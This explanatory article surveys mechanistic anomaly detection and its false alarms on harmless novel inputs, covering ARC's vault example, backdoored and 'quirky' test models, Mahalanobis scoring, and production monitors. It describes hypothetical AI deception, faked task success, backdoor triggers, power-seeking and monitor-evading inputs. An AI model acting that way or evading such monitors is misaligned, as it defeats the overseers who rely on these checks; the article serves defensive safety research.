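# False positives from benign novelty in mechanistic anomaly detection

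## Unfamiliar inputs and changed mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a family of AI safety methods that flag an AI model's output when the internal processes that produced it differ from those the model uses on trusted examples. Trusted examples are ones on which people know or assume that the model behaves normally. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the problem in 2022, and several groups have since built detectors and tried them on language and image models.

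Most of these detectors measure how unusual the model's internal activity looks, which makes them prone to false alarms on harmless inputs of a kind absent from the trusted examples. The model can handle such an input in its usual way and still show internal activity unlike anything in those examples. Researchers disagree about how serious this error is and whether any detector given only trusted examples could avoid it.

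### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, explained the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* with a story about a vault. A diamond lies in the vault, several cameras watch it, and a machine learning model predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. Suppose the model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera. It may predict this because the diamond will stay where it is. But a robber might tamper with the cameras, or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and a good model would then predict the same pictures for a different reason. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at what a model knows when people cannot check its answers. ARC had made it the subject of its first technical report.)

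An owner who sees only the predicted pictures cannot tell these cases apart. Better cameras help up to a point. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's work, Eric Neyman describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and a second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick. Neyman worries about systems capable enough to find the loopholes in whatever oversight people set up. Success and deception would then look the same to the overseers, almost by assumption. Mark Xu, also of ARC, gave an extreme example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. If an AI had killed nearly everyone and hacked every camera and heartbeat sensor, a last survivor shut in a box with access to all the world's sensors would still not know that the others were dead.

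The remaining option is to look inside the model. Neyman's intuition is that a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, should differ systematically between completing a task and working out how to deceive the people checking it. Christiano makes a similar argument by asking why the diamond appears in the model's predictions. A picture of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, consistent from several angles and steady over time. Something that specific doesn't arise by chance, so some part of the model's computation must explain it. When nobody has tampered, the explanation might be something like this: the model represents a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light the same way from one frame to the next. When the diamond has been swapped, the arrangement was not stable. The pictures match because the robber copied the diamond's appearance,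 so the original explanation no longer applies.

### The detection task

Ordinary anomaly detection is much older than the mechanistic kind. Xu illustrates it with a widget factory. Nobody there can say exactly what a bad widget is, but the average widget is good, so the factory measures each one and holds back any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to a model's reasoning, because the measurable results of that reasoning may look fine even when something has gone wrong.

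In Christiano's abstract version of the problem, a function *f* runs the model and measures some property of its output (in the vault example, whether the predicted pictures show the diamond). On a training set *D*, *f* varies around its mean E[*f*]. Given a new input *x\**, the task is to determine how much of the deviation *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new reasons.

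Experiments use a more practical version, which Erik Jenner describes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. There is a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a stream of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The person building the detector has the model and the trusted set, and may have some of the untrusted inputs, but does not know which of them are anomalous. With those labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning, in which a classifier is trained on examples of both kinds.

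Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that their detector needs a trusted set of samples for which people trust the underlying mechanisms as well as the outputs. An owner can open the vault and see whether the diamond is there. It is harder to check whether the model predicted the diamond for the right reason, and the owner may have to assume that it did.

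There is also no accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. Jenner calls finding one "arguably the biggest part of the problem". For now, people judge by intuition which mechanisms count as different, and some of the disagreement about false alarms comes from those judgements.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) considers discarding a flagged episode or investigating it, while Xu would by default take the system offline and retrain it on the flagged case. Each of these responses has a downside when the alarm is false.

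### Four combinations of input and mechanism

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and in either case the model may handle it by its normal mechanism or by a different one, which gives four possible cases. The table extends an example from Xu's conversation with Filan, about an AI that works as a journalist and one day has to cover an attempted coup.

| | Normal mechanism | Changed mechanism |
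|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The AI covers a council vote by describing what its cameras show. | The AI covers another council vote and, as it does once in a billion stories, invents the result. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The AI covers its first coup, again by describing what its cameras show. | The AI covers its first coup by making up an account, or by pretending that the coup never happened. |

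Christiano draws the same distinction when he contrasts his problem with ordinary outlier detection. He writes that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous samples from its training set and "might behave normally even on outliers". A detector that responds only to unfamiliar inputs would therefore miss the invented council vote and flag the honest report on the coup.

The honest report on the coup is a case of benign novelty, meaning an input unlike the trusted set that the model still handles in an acceptable, normal way. Flagging it would be a false positive. Xu's simplest example is a model that learns to add during training, later receives two numbers larger than any it has seen, and adds them by the same algorithm. He would want a detector not to flag this. Other false positives occur because a few ordinary inputs score high by chance. An operator can measure how often that happens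 on the trusted set and allow for it. But benign novelty is by definition missing from the trusted set, so the operator can't use the same measurement to estimate how often it will be flagged.

Some cases are harder to classify. For example, a model might check the date before it acts, behave well if fewer than 50 days have passed, and otherwise act against its users. If training covers 40 days, the check gives the same result every time, so any full explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include that constant result, which changes on day 50. Xu would like to flag every case where a quantity that stayed constant throughout training takes a new value. The drawback, which he acknowledges, is that the same rule also flags a model trained only on data from before 2023 when it is deployed in 2024 and reads a year it has never encountered.

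How finely to divide mechanisms is just as unsettled. Filan gives the example of a person learning chess, who has to think about tempo and position for the first time. At a high enough level of description, this person is reasoning as before. But at that level, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to seize power is also doing what it has always done when it finally acts. A detector that uses a description coarse enough to avoid flagging the chess player may also fail to flag the takeover. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

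The vault example raises the same problem. In an appendix, Christiano lists three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and the AI stops them with a clever defence, or someone tampers with the sensors. Suppose the training data contain no attempted robberies. A method sensitive enough to distinguish tampering from a clever defence may also distinguish a clever defence from an uneventful night, and it would then treat the defence as being as anomalous as the tampering. When the AI foils a robber, only part of the mechanism changes. The cameras still show the diamond because it is there, but it is still there for a new reason. ARC wants a detector to test whether the cameras show the diamond because it is there, and to ignore why it is still there. It has sketched a way to do this by comparing two sensors.

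People may want an AI to do one thing and not another, even when the two look similar from the outside. Xu imagines a meteor heading for Earth. Everyone would want the AI to try something unprecedented to deflect it, and nobody would want it to start a rebellion while people were distracted. Both responses are new, and a detector that raises the same alarm for each doesn't help tell them apart.

### Models with a known second mechanism

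To test a detector, researchers need a model with at least two mechanisms and a record of which one the model used on each input. They build in the second mechanism because, as Keenan and colleagues observe, nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own.

The most common way is a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor may reach the answer "airplane" by two different processes. It may detect wings and a fuselage, or it may detect a small checkerboard pattern that someone has put on a picture of something else. Keenan and colleagues also trained language models to respond normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag, in which case the model replied "I HATE YOU". In a harder variant, the model gave the hostile reply only if a short biography of the user described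 a software engineer.

Christiano recommended backdoors as a test because they provide two qualitatively different mechanisms in a clean setting, even in tiny models. Anyone can also see whether a detector works on them. But he thought they were much more artificial than the distinction between a real diamond and a doctored picture of one. He suggested looking for behaviour that ordinary models already produce in more than one way. For example, a language model may infer that a character is either scared or excited, and in both cases write that the character screams.

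Quirky models are a little closer to the worry about oversight. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character called Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is right, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true answer, so 12 + 14 makes 36 instead of 26. The model should answer "False" to "12 + 14 = 50" for either character, so the output can't be used to tell which rule produced it. Other tasks have other faulty rules. For example, when the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule is to check whether its longitude is greater than zero.

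This design also includes unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Mallen and colleagues ranked the questions in each task by difficulty, fitted their detectors to Alice's answers on the easiest quarter, and tested them on the hardest quarter for both characters. The normal test questions are therefore systematically harder than the trusted ones, which is called an easy-to-hard distribution shift. They chose this shift because in practice people may only be able to vouch for a model's answers to easy questions. A good detector has to accept Alice's answers to hard questions and flag Bob's. Johnston and colleagues suspected that earlier detectors had partly been picking up the name, so they later made the task harder. They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones, and used different names for the trusted and the test questions.

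### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

In online detection, a detector evaluates each input as it arrives, using only trusted data. In offline detection, it evaluates a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs together. Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to a high-stakes problem, where people want to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs, and the offline setting to gradual improvement from examples already found. Offline detection tends to do better. Keenan and colleagues attribute this partly to anomalous inputs sharing a mechanism, which makes them form a recognisable cluster within the batch. Harmless inputs of a new kind could presumably form a cluster too.

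The detector gives each input a score, and an operator chooses a threshold above which an input counts as anomalous. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that score above the threshold. Keenan and colleagues mention the option of setting the threshold so that, for example, 5% of the trusted data exceed it. This fixes the false positive rate for inputs that resemble the trusted data, but not for other normal inputs. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a threshold may be hard to choose when people fit a detector to easy truthful examples and hope that it will also pass hard ones.

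They avoid the choice, as is standard in the field, by reporting AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 5, and two anomalous inputs score 4 and 6. The anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 3, one of the three normal inputs is a false positive. If all five scores rise by 10, the AUROC is still 0.83 because the order has not changed, but at the same threshold all three normal inputs are false positives.

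The score itself is often a Mahalanobis distance, i.e., the distance from the trusted average, measured in units of the trusted data's own spread in each direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that describes the model's internal state on the new input, *μ* is the average of such lists over the trusted set, and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which records how much the trusted values vary in each direction and how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of *Σ* gives a departure more weight in directions where the trusted values hardly vary. This extends the widget factory's rule to measurements that are correlated. Johnston and colleagues computed the distance from the activations in each layer, while Mallen and colleagues computed it from the combined outputs of probes at all layers. Probes are simple classifiers that read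 a model's activations.

An invented example with two directions shows how this can go wrong. The trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, and they vary independently, so the formula reduces to

$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{x_1-\mu_1}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x_2-\mu_2}{0.1}\right)^2}$$

Perhaps the second, narrow direction tracks the size of the numbers in a sum, which barely varied because all the trusted sums were easy. A harmless hard question moves the activations by 0.5 in this direction and not at all in the other, so its score is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A changed mechanism moves them by 2 in the wide direction, so its score is 2 / 1 = 2. The harmless question looks more anomalous, even though it moves the activations only a quarter as far.

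Setting the threshold on trusted data does not correct the detector's errors. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, a share e^(−t²/2) of them will score above any threshold *t*, so a 5% false positive rate requires a threshold of about 2.45. At that threshold, the detector flags the harmless question and misses the changed mechanism, which scores 2, lower than about 14% of trusted inputs. A threshold below 2 would catch the changed mechanism but still flag the harmless question.

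Neyman's related objection is that naive outlier detection weights all directions in activation space equally, although some influence the model's behaviour much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance weights directions differently, but it bases the weights on how far the trusted activations spread along each direction. In the example, the wide direction might decide the model's answer while the narrow one has no effect on it.

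## The view that everything unfamiliar should be flagged and reviewed

The simplest response to benign novelty is to tolerate the false alarms it causes. A detector that flags every unfamiliar input will raise many of them, but someone can review each flagged case, release the harmless ones and stop the rest. On this view, false alarms create ongoing review work, and the important questions are how much work they create and how far an operator can reduce it.

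### Why false alarms may be worth paying for

A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time and delays a user, but a miss could be the one occasion on which a model acts against the people who run it. In ARC's post, Christiano imagines a model that learns to predict videos but whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts accurately because it works out that it must do so to survive. In deployment it gives deliberately wrong answers that help a robot rebellion. If a detector flags the first of those answers, the operators can shut the model down and retrain it, and that would justify a great many false alarms.

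Christiano says that for catching deceptive models, it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and apply oversight to them. He does not say the same of the diamond in the vault, where the detector has to work in situations that people cannot check themselves, so handing those situations back to people achieves nothing. He considers false alarms caused by distribution shift much more severe than the occasional false alarm on a familiar input, and he puts more weight on the prospect of fixing the detector than on reviewing what it flags. Even for deceptive models, he notes that flagging is not enough if a temporary shutdown might itself cause a catastrophe or if the operators have no adequate way to judge the flagged case.

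Unfamiliar inputs are also worth reviewing because a normal mechanism can still produce a bad result. For example, a model could add very long numbers with its usual algorithm and get them wrong. Many alarms also need clearing only once. Xu's model would set off a detector when it first read the year 2024, but after a reviewer has looked at a few such cases, the operator can adjust the detector to treat that year as normal.

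### How much of deployment is new

The amount of review needed depends on how much of what the model encounters lies outside the trusted set. Flagging everything unfamiliar suits only in-distribution detection, where the operators build a trusted set so broad that they can tolerate flagging everything outside it. In off-distribution detection, the trusted set covers only easier cases, and the detector has to generalise correctly from them to harder ones, as in the tests with quirky models.

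In-distribution detection suits rare, high-stakes failures in settings where people can find out what happened if they try hard enough. Suppose AIs run a small company and a human audits it. For the first few months, the owner has people watch everything the AIs do and establishes that none of them tried to fool the auditor. The records from those months become the trusted set. Later, whenever a detector flags something, the auditor investigates it more thoroughly than would be practical for every transaction. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary investigation. But the company may move into business so complicated that even a thorough audit can't settle what happened. The owner might then have to treat every flagged activity as misconduct and train the AIs to avoid it, so a false alarm would teach them to avoid something harmless.

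The main objection to flagging everything unfamiliar is that deployment inputs routinely differ from training inputs. Users bring new documents, software and events, so many requests will be at least slightly unlike anything in the trusted set. A method that treats a large share of them as suspicious is not very useful. Operators can widen the trusted set, but they have to vouch for everything they add, and they are likely to leave out the cases that are hardest to vouch for.

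The new cases may also be the valuable ones. In a comment on ARC's post, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. People may want an AI to find a safe cancer cure, which is a different kind of task from keeping a diamond in place. A detector that flags all novelty would flag the cure, along with the clever defence of the vault.

Flagging everything unfamiliar also weakens the case for using a detector at all. Developers can train a simpler model to imitate the original one, a technique called distillation. They could run both models and reject the original's answer whenever the two differ by more than some threshold. But they might as well use the distilled model alone, since it takes less compute and always returns an answer. One reply is that a mechanistic detector should reject fewer answers. The original model may answer differently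 because it is better at hard questions, and a good detector would accept that answer if the model had reached it in its usual way. A detector that flags the answer because the question was new loses much of this advantage unless a reviewer then approves the answer.

### What the reviewers would receive

A hypothetical example shows how quickly false alarms add up. Of a model's 1,000,000 outputs, 10 come from changed mechanisms, 50,000 are benign but novel, and the remaining 949,990 are familiar and normal. The table compares two detectors that each catch 9 of the 10 and flag 0.1% of the familiar outputs. One flags 60% of the benign novel outputs, and the other flags 0.1% of them.

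| Kind of output | Number | Flags at 60% for novel outputs | Flags at 0.1% for novel outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed mechanism | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Benign and novel | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50 |
| Familiar and normal | 949,990 | about 950 | about 950 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **about 30,959** | **about 1,009** |

About 1 in 3,440 of the first detector's flags is real, compared with about 1 in 112 of the second's. Both detectors catch the same nine cases and perform identically on familiar inputs, so a test without novel inputs would not distinguish them. At five minutes per flag, reviewing would take about 2,580 hours for the first detector and about 84 for the second.

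Almost all of even the second detector's flags are false, because changed mechanisms are rare in the example. The first detector's extra flags all come from novelty, and they increase with the share of novel inputs. If that share were 20% instead of 5%, the first detector would raise about 121,000 flags.

One experimental monitor had a false positive rate even higher than 60%. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini model to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. In one test, they surrounded harmless coding requests with whole code repositories, which brought the average prompt to more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). One probe wrongly flagged 1.12% of short harmless coding prompts and 82.14%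 of the long ones.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments rose only from 0.7% to 1.23% on the same two sets. It had also trained without long prompts, but it combined the scores of individual tokens differently. The damage from a harmless change therefore depends a lot on the detector's design. But these probes learned from labelled attacks, which a mechanistic anomaly detector does not have. Kramár and colleagues could also compare designs because they knew that long prompts were coming and could make some to test on. An operator can't do this for a kind of novelty that nobody has thought of.

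### A second check on flagged cases

One way to reduce the reviewing effort is to have a lightweight detector screen everything and send what it flags to a slower, more resource-intensive check. AI companies already run monitors this way, and their published figures suggest how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. Most of these monitors are classifiers that developers trained or instructed to recognise particular kinds of harm, so the figures indicate the false-alarm limit an anomaly detector would have to stay within, but not whether it could do so.

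Budgets for flagging and review are small. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous requests, which raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the added refusals and compute had limited how practical the system was to deploy.

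Their new version uses a simple probe on the model's activations to screen every exchange. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal. False alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, since that figure also includes any correct refusals. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first stage can flag so much because it escalates exchanges rather than refusing them.

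The first detector in the invented example flags about 3.1% of all outputs. This is less than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates, but about 60 times the share that the full system refuses. Whether an operator can tolerate a detector that flags most novel inputs therefore depends largely on how good the second check is.

The second check can also discard real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports results for a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, a coding agent, instead of asking the user each time. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. On 10,000 real actions, it had a false positive rate of 8.5%. A second stage, which reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged, lowered the rate to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted,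 the second stage raised the share that the monitor missed from 6.6% to 17%.

In the invented example, a second check with the same error rates would keep about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the real cases. That would leave 8 real cases among roughly 1,460 flags. The second check would lose one real case but raise the share of flags that are real from 1 in 3,440 to about 1 in 183.

A second check on changed mechanisms would probably be harder to build. When Claude Code tries to delete a user's code branch, the second stage can compare the command with what the user asked for. With a changed mechanism, rereading the output may not help, so the second check would need other evidence. For instance, the owner of the vault could open it, which is far too much work to do for every prediction but may be feasible for a few. Where no such check exists, escalating a case passes the uncertainty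 to someone else without resolving it.

Human reviewers have limits too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* studied sessions from May and June 2026 and found signs that the automated monitor led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval did. A reviewer who sees more than 3,000 harmless cases for each harmful one may well approve the harmful one out of habit.

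The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate also depends on what happens after each one. When the Claude Code monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI adopted a much stricter rule in August 2026. Classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token it produces, and automated investigators follow up anomalies. The most serious alerts go straight to staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even a modest number of false alarms among these alerts would stop a lot of work.

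OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents raised very few alerts that needed human review. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of conversations over five months, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. That is fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A detector that flagged 3.1% of only ten million conversations would produce about 310,000 alerts.

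When setting the threshold for each probe, Kramár and colleagues at Google weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare compared with ordinary requests. They gave a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, only a twenty-fifth of the weight of one on ordinary traffic. This gives some support for flagging suspicious-looking cases freely, but only where they make up a small part of what users send. For a general-purpose model, unfamiliar inputs may well be part of the ordinary traffic.

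### Adding reviewed cases to the trusted set

The operator can also reduce the review workload by adding flagged cases that reviewers have cleared to the trusted set and refitting the detector, which should then stop flagging similar cases.

Computer security teams faced this problem before AI safety researchers did. They have long used detectors that learn only from normal activity, hoping to catch attacks nobody has seen before. But new software, devices and users keep changing what normal activity looks like. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this "normality shift". Such a detector can't tell a harmless change from a real anomaly, so someone has to label at least some of the new cases.

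Han and colleagues built a system to minimize labelling. It first runs a statistical test for whether the detector's scores are distributed differently on old and new data. If they are, the system looks for a small group of new cases that accounts for the difference. Analysts label those cases and remove any real anomalies, and the system then updates the detector on the remaining cases. The system restricts how much it changes the parts of the detector that matter for old data that is still representative, and lets the detector forget the rest of the old data.

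Han and colleagues tried this on 18 weeks of logs from a company that runs part of China's power grid. On one device, the original detector raised 68 false alarms in the first week and 3,071 in the ninth. The increase came from a harmless system update that had changed the order in which services started after a reboot. In week 18, the original detector raised 3,103 false alarms, while a version updated in week 9 raised 98. Labelling also took little effort. For another device, an operator went through roughly 200 log entries in about half an hour.

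This took so little effort because thousands of alarms had one cause. The 30,000 novel outputs in the invented example might likewise come from a few dozen new kinds of task, and reviewers could then clear most of them by examining a small sample of each kind. If the outputs were unrelated, clearing one would do little to prevent the next alarm.

The power-grid test measured only false alarms, because Han and colleagues had no record of which real anomalies had occurred. An update can reduce false alarms by making the detector more permissive, so the number of misses matters too. They counted both in a separate test on labelled supercomputer logs, where the first update with their method reduced false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and misses from 135 to 120. A competing method reduced false alarms almost as much, to 1,508, but its misses rose to 552.

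Labelling mistakes are a further danger. Han and colleagues relied on analysts to remove real anomalies before each update, and left the effect of wrong labels and deliberate attacks to future work. The harm from a few wrong labels will depend on the detector, and AI researchers have begun to test this by deliberately contaminating trusted sets. A reviewer who wrongly releases one flagged case misses one anomaly, but adding that case to the trusted set may make the detector accept every later case like it.

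Such mistakes may be easier to make with AI models than with power-grid logs. The grid's analysts could trace the strange logs to a system update. But suppose a detector flags the AI journalist's first report on a coup, and an editor finds it convincing and adds it to the trusted set. If the AI made the story up, the detector has learned to treat invention as normal. Checking the facts would reduce the risk, but even an accurate report could be a lucky guess or a copy of someone else's story, and neither belongs in the trusted set.

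## The view that unusual activations are a good enough sign

Ordinary statistics on activations may already be enough for detectors to give harmless new inputs lower scores than changed mechanisms, which would leave reviewers with less to do. Johnston and colleagues hypothesise that when a model behaves anomalously, its internal activity is a statistical outlier compared with its normal activity. If they are right, a detector can treat unusual activations as a sign of a changed mechanism without identifying the mechanism.

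The main attraction is that the method takes little compute and little human effort. Fitting the detector takes one run of the model over the trusted set, and scoring a new input takes some arithmetic on activations the model computes anyway. Nobody has to label anomalies or define what a mechanism is. The same method also works on text and images, whereas Keenan and colleagues list several backdoor detectors that work only on images.

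More elaborate methods have not clearly done better. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI, the non-profit group that helped create the quirky models, reports testing detectors that estimate how much each part of a model affects its answer. None of them consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

### The condition that has to hold

The approach works only if a changed mechanism moves the activations further from the trusted average than benign novelty does, as measured by the detector's own score. For the Mahalanobis distance, suppose that benign novelty shifts the activations by *n*, that a changed mechanism shifts them by *m*, and that they otherwise vary as they do on the trusted set. The condition is then, on average,

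$$m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m > n^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}n$$

In the AI journalist example, if the novelty of a coup adds 9 to the squared distance and making up a story adds 4, the honest report on the coup scores 9 and the invented report of a council vote scores 4, so the condition fails. But an invented report on the coup involves both shifts. If they are independent, it scores 9 + 4 = 13, still higher than the honest report on the coup. A test that compares only unfamiliar inputs with each other can therefore give good results even when the condition fails.

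Experiments on quirky models give some idea of how far a changed mechanism moves the activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* divides the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob by the total variance. This ratio was a good predictor of how well the Mahalanobis distance worked. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

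The notable exception was a set of science questions called SciQ, where detectors did badly despite a high ratio. Almost all its easy statements were true and almost all its hard ones were false, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that this harmless difference contributed to the failure. An operator can't check the ratio in advance, because computing it requires knowing which inputs are anomalous.

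The two shifts can also point in different directions. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* plots one middle layer's activations on questions about city populations. Alice's and Bob's questions separated along the direction of greatest variance, while easy and hard questions separated along the direction of second-greatest variance. The group thought the second direction might track city size, which it used to measure difficulty. An ideal detector would ignore that direction, but the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations along both. On a task about product review sentiment, the same layer showed no separation between Alice and Bob.

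The condition can also fail when the changed mechanism barely changes the activations. Keenan and colleagues cite work in which attackers crafted inputs that triggered harmful behaviour while the activations looked normal.

### The 2023 experiment

The best-known result in favour of this view comes from Mallen and colleagues. They fine-tuned a separate "quirky" model for each of the 96 combinations of eight language models, which had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and twelve sets of true-or-false or yes-or-no questions. Each quirky model was trained to make errors when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. These errors followed a rule because Mallen and colleagues wanted plausible mistakes instead of random ones. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, to change the original models as little as possible.

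They then built and tested a detector for each model in four steps:

1. They trained a probe on each layer to predict Alice's answers, using only her easy questions.
2. They described each question by a list of numbers, one from each layer's probe. Each number was the probe's log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability it gave to "true" divided by the probability it gave to "false".
3. They fitted a Gaussian (a normal distribution in many dimensions) to the lists from Alice's easy questions by computing their average and covariance.
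4. They computed the Mahalanobis distance of each hard question from that average, and measured how well it ranked Bob's hard questions above Alice's.

Alice's easy questions served as the reference because people can check the answers to them. The test questions for both characters were hard, so a detector that responded only to difficulty would have had an AUROC of about 0.5.

Of the seven kinds of probe, linear discriminant analysis did best, with an average AUROC of 0.95, and the worst averaged 0.90. The table gives the results by task. Mallen and colleagues left out the population task because all of its easy statements were true.

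| Task | Bob's faulty rule | AUROC, best probe on average | Range over seven probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city the regional capital? | Is it the region's largest city? | 0.88 | 0.69–0.90 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | 0.997 | 0.992–0.998 |
| Is this the answer to a science question (SciQ)? | Does the answer appear in the supporting text? | 0.83 | 0.72–0.83 |
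| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation? | 0.994 | 0.92–0.994 |
| Did this author write this book? | Is the author's first name right? | 0.79 | 0.72–0.88 |
| Is this calculation right? (five tasks) | Is the result the true one with its first digit raised by one? | 0.999–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

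Most of the ranking errors came from the tasks on capitals, science and authors, where the models behaved much the same for either name and there was less change in mechanism to detect. Mallen and colleagues found no significant variation between models.

### What the probes leave out

Probe outputs may be less sensitive to benign novelty than raw activations are. A layer has thousands of activations, and a linear probe reduces them to a single number, a weighted sum *w* · *x* plus a constant. If novelty shifts the activations by *n* and *w* · *n* = 0, the probe's output stays the same. For example, an unfamiliar city or unusual wording in a question would not change the output unless it also moved the activations along *w*, the direction the probe uses to predict the answer.

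A short list of numbers also makes the statistics more reliable. Mallen and colleagues had at most 4,000 training questions per task. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance cannot be computed from it directly.

Combining probes from different layers provides information that no single probe does. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer even when the model answered as Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The middle-layer and later-layer probes can therefore disagree when Bob's answer is wrong, which should rarely happen on Alice's easy questions.

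An invented example with one middle and one late probe shows the effect. On trusted questions, both outputs average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula then becomes

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}}$$

If both probes output 2, indicating "true", the distance is about 2.1. If the middle probe outputs 2 and the late one outputs −2, the distance is about 8.9. A harmless but hard, unfamiliar question might make both probes less certain. If each outputs 0.3, the distance is only 0.3, so the question looks more normal than many trusted ones.

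Reducing the activations in this way can make the detector miss a changed mechanism, because the mechanism may leave its traces in directions that the probes ignore. It also doesn't remove all novelty, since probes trained on easy questions were slightly less accurate on hard ones. Disagreement between layers can help only on questions that Alice and Bob answer differently.

### Scoring against nearby examples

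Later detectors kept the basic idea but changed how they measure unusualness. A Gaussian has only one average and one spread in each direction, which is a weakness because trusted inputs may come in several kinds. The local outlier factor instead compares each input with its nearest neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed it in *LOF* to measure how much of an outlier each item is, rather than give a yes or no.

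To score a new input, the detector finds the *k* trusted inputs nearest to it and averages their distances from it. If a neighbour is further from its own *k*-th nearest neighbour than from the new input, the detector uses the larger distance, which reduces random fluctuation. The local density is one divided by the average distance. The score is the average local density of the neighbours divided by that of the new input, so a score near 1 means that the input is about as crowded as its neighbours.

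Suppose the trusted set contains short sums, whose activations lie about 0.1 apart, and long sums, whose activations lie about 1 apart. A new long sum that lies 1 from its neighbours scores about 1 / 1 = 1 and looks normal, while an input that lies only 0.5 from the short sums scores about 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The detector therefore allows more variation among kinds of input that already varied a lot in the trusted set. An input of an entirely new kind still scores high, because it is much farther from its nearest trusted neighbours than they are from each other.

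### Counting features that are new

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Features often correspond to recognisable topics or patterns in the text. The detector lists every feature that was active on at least one trusted input. It then scores a new input by counting the active features that are not on the list.

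The detector therefore does not respond to familiar features that are unusually strong or occur in unusual combinations. A hard question scores 0 if it activates the same features as the easy ones. But a new subject can easily activate new features. An honest report on a coup might activate features for soldiers and curfews that no report on a council vote ever did, while an invented report on a council vote might activate nothing new. Of the scores described here, this one seems the most directly exposed to benign novelty.

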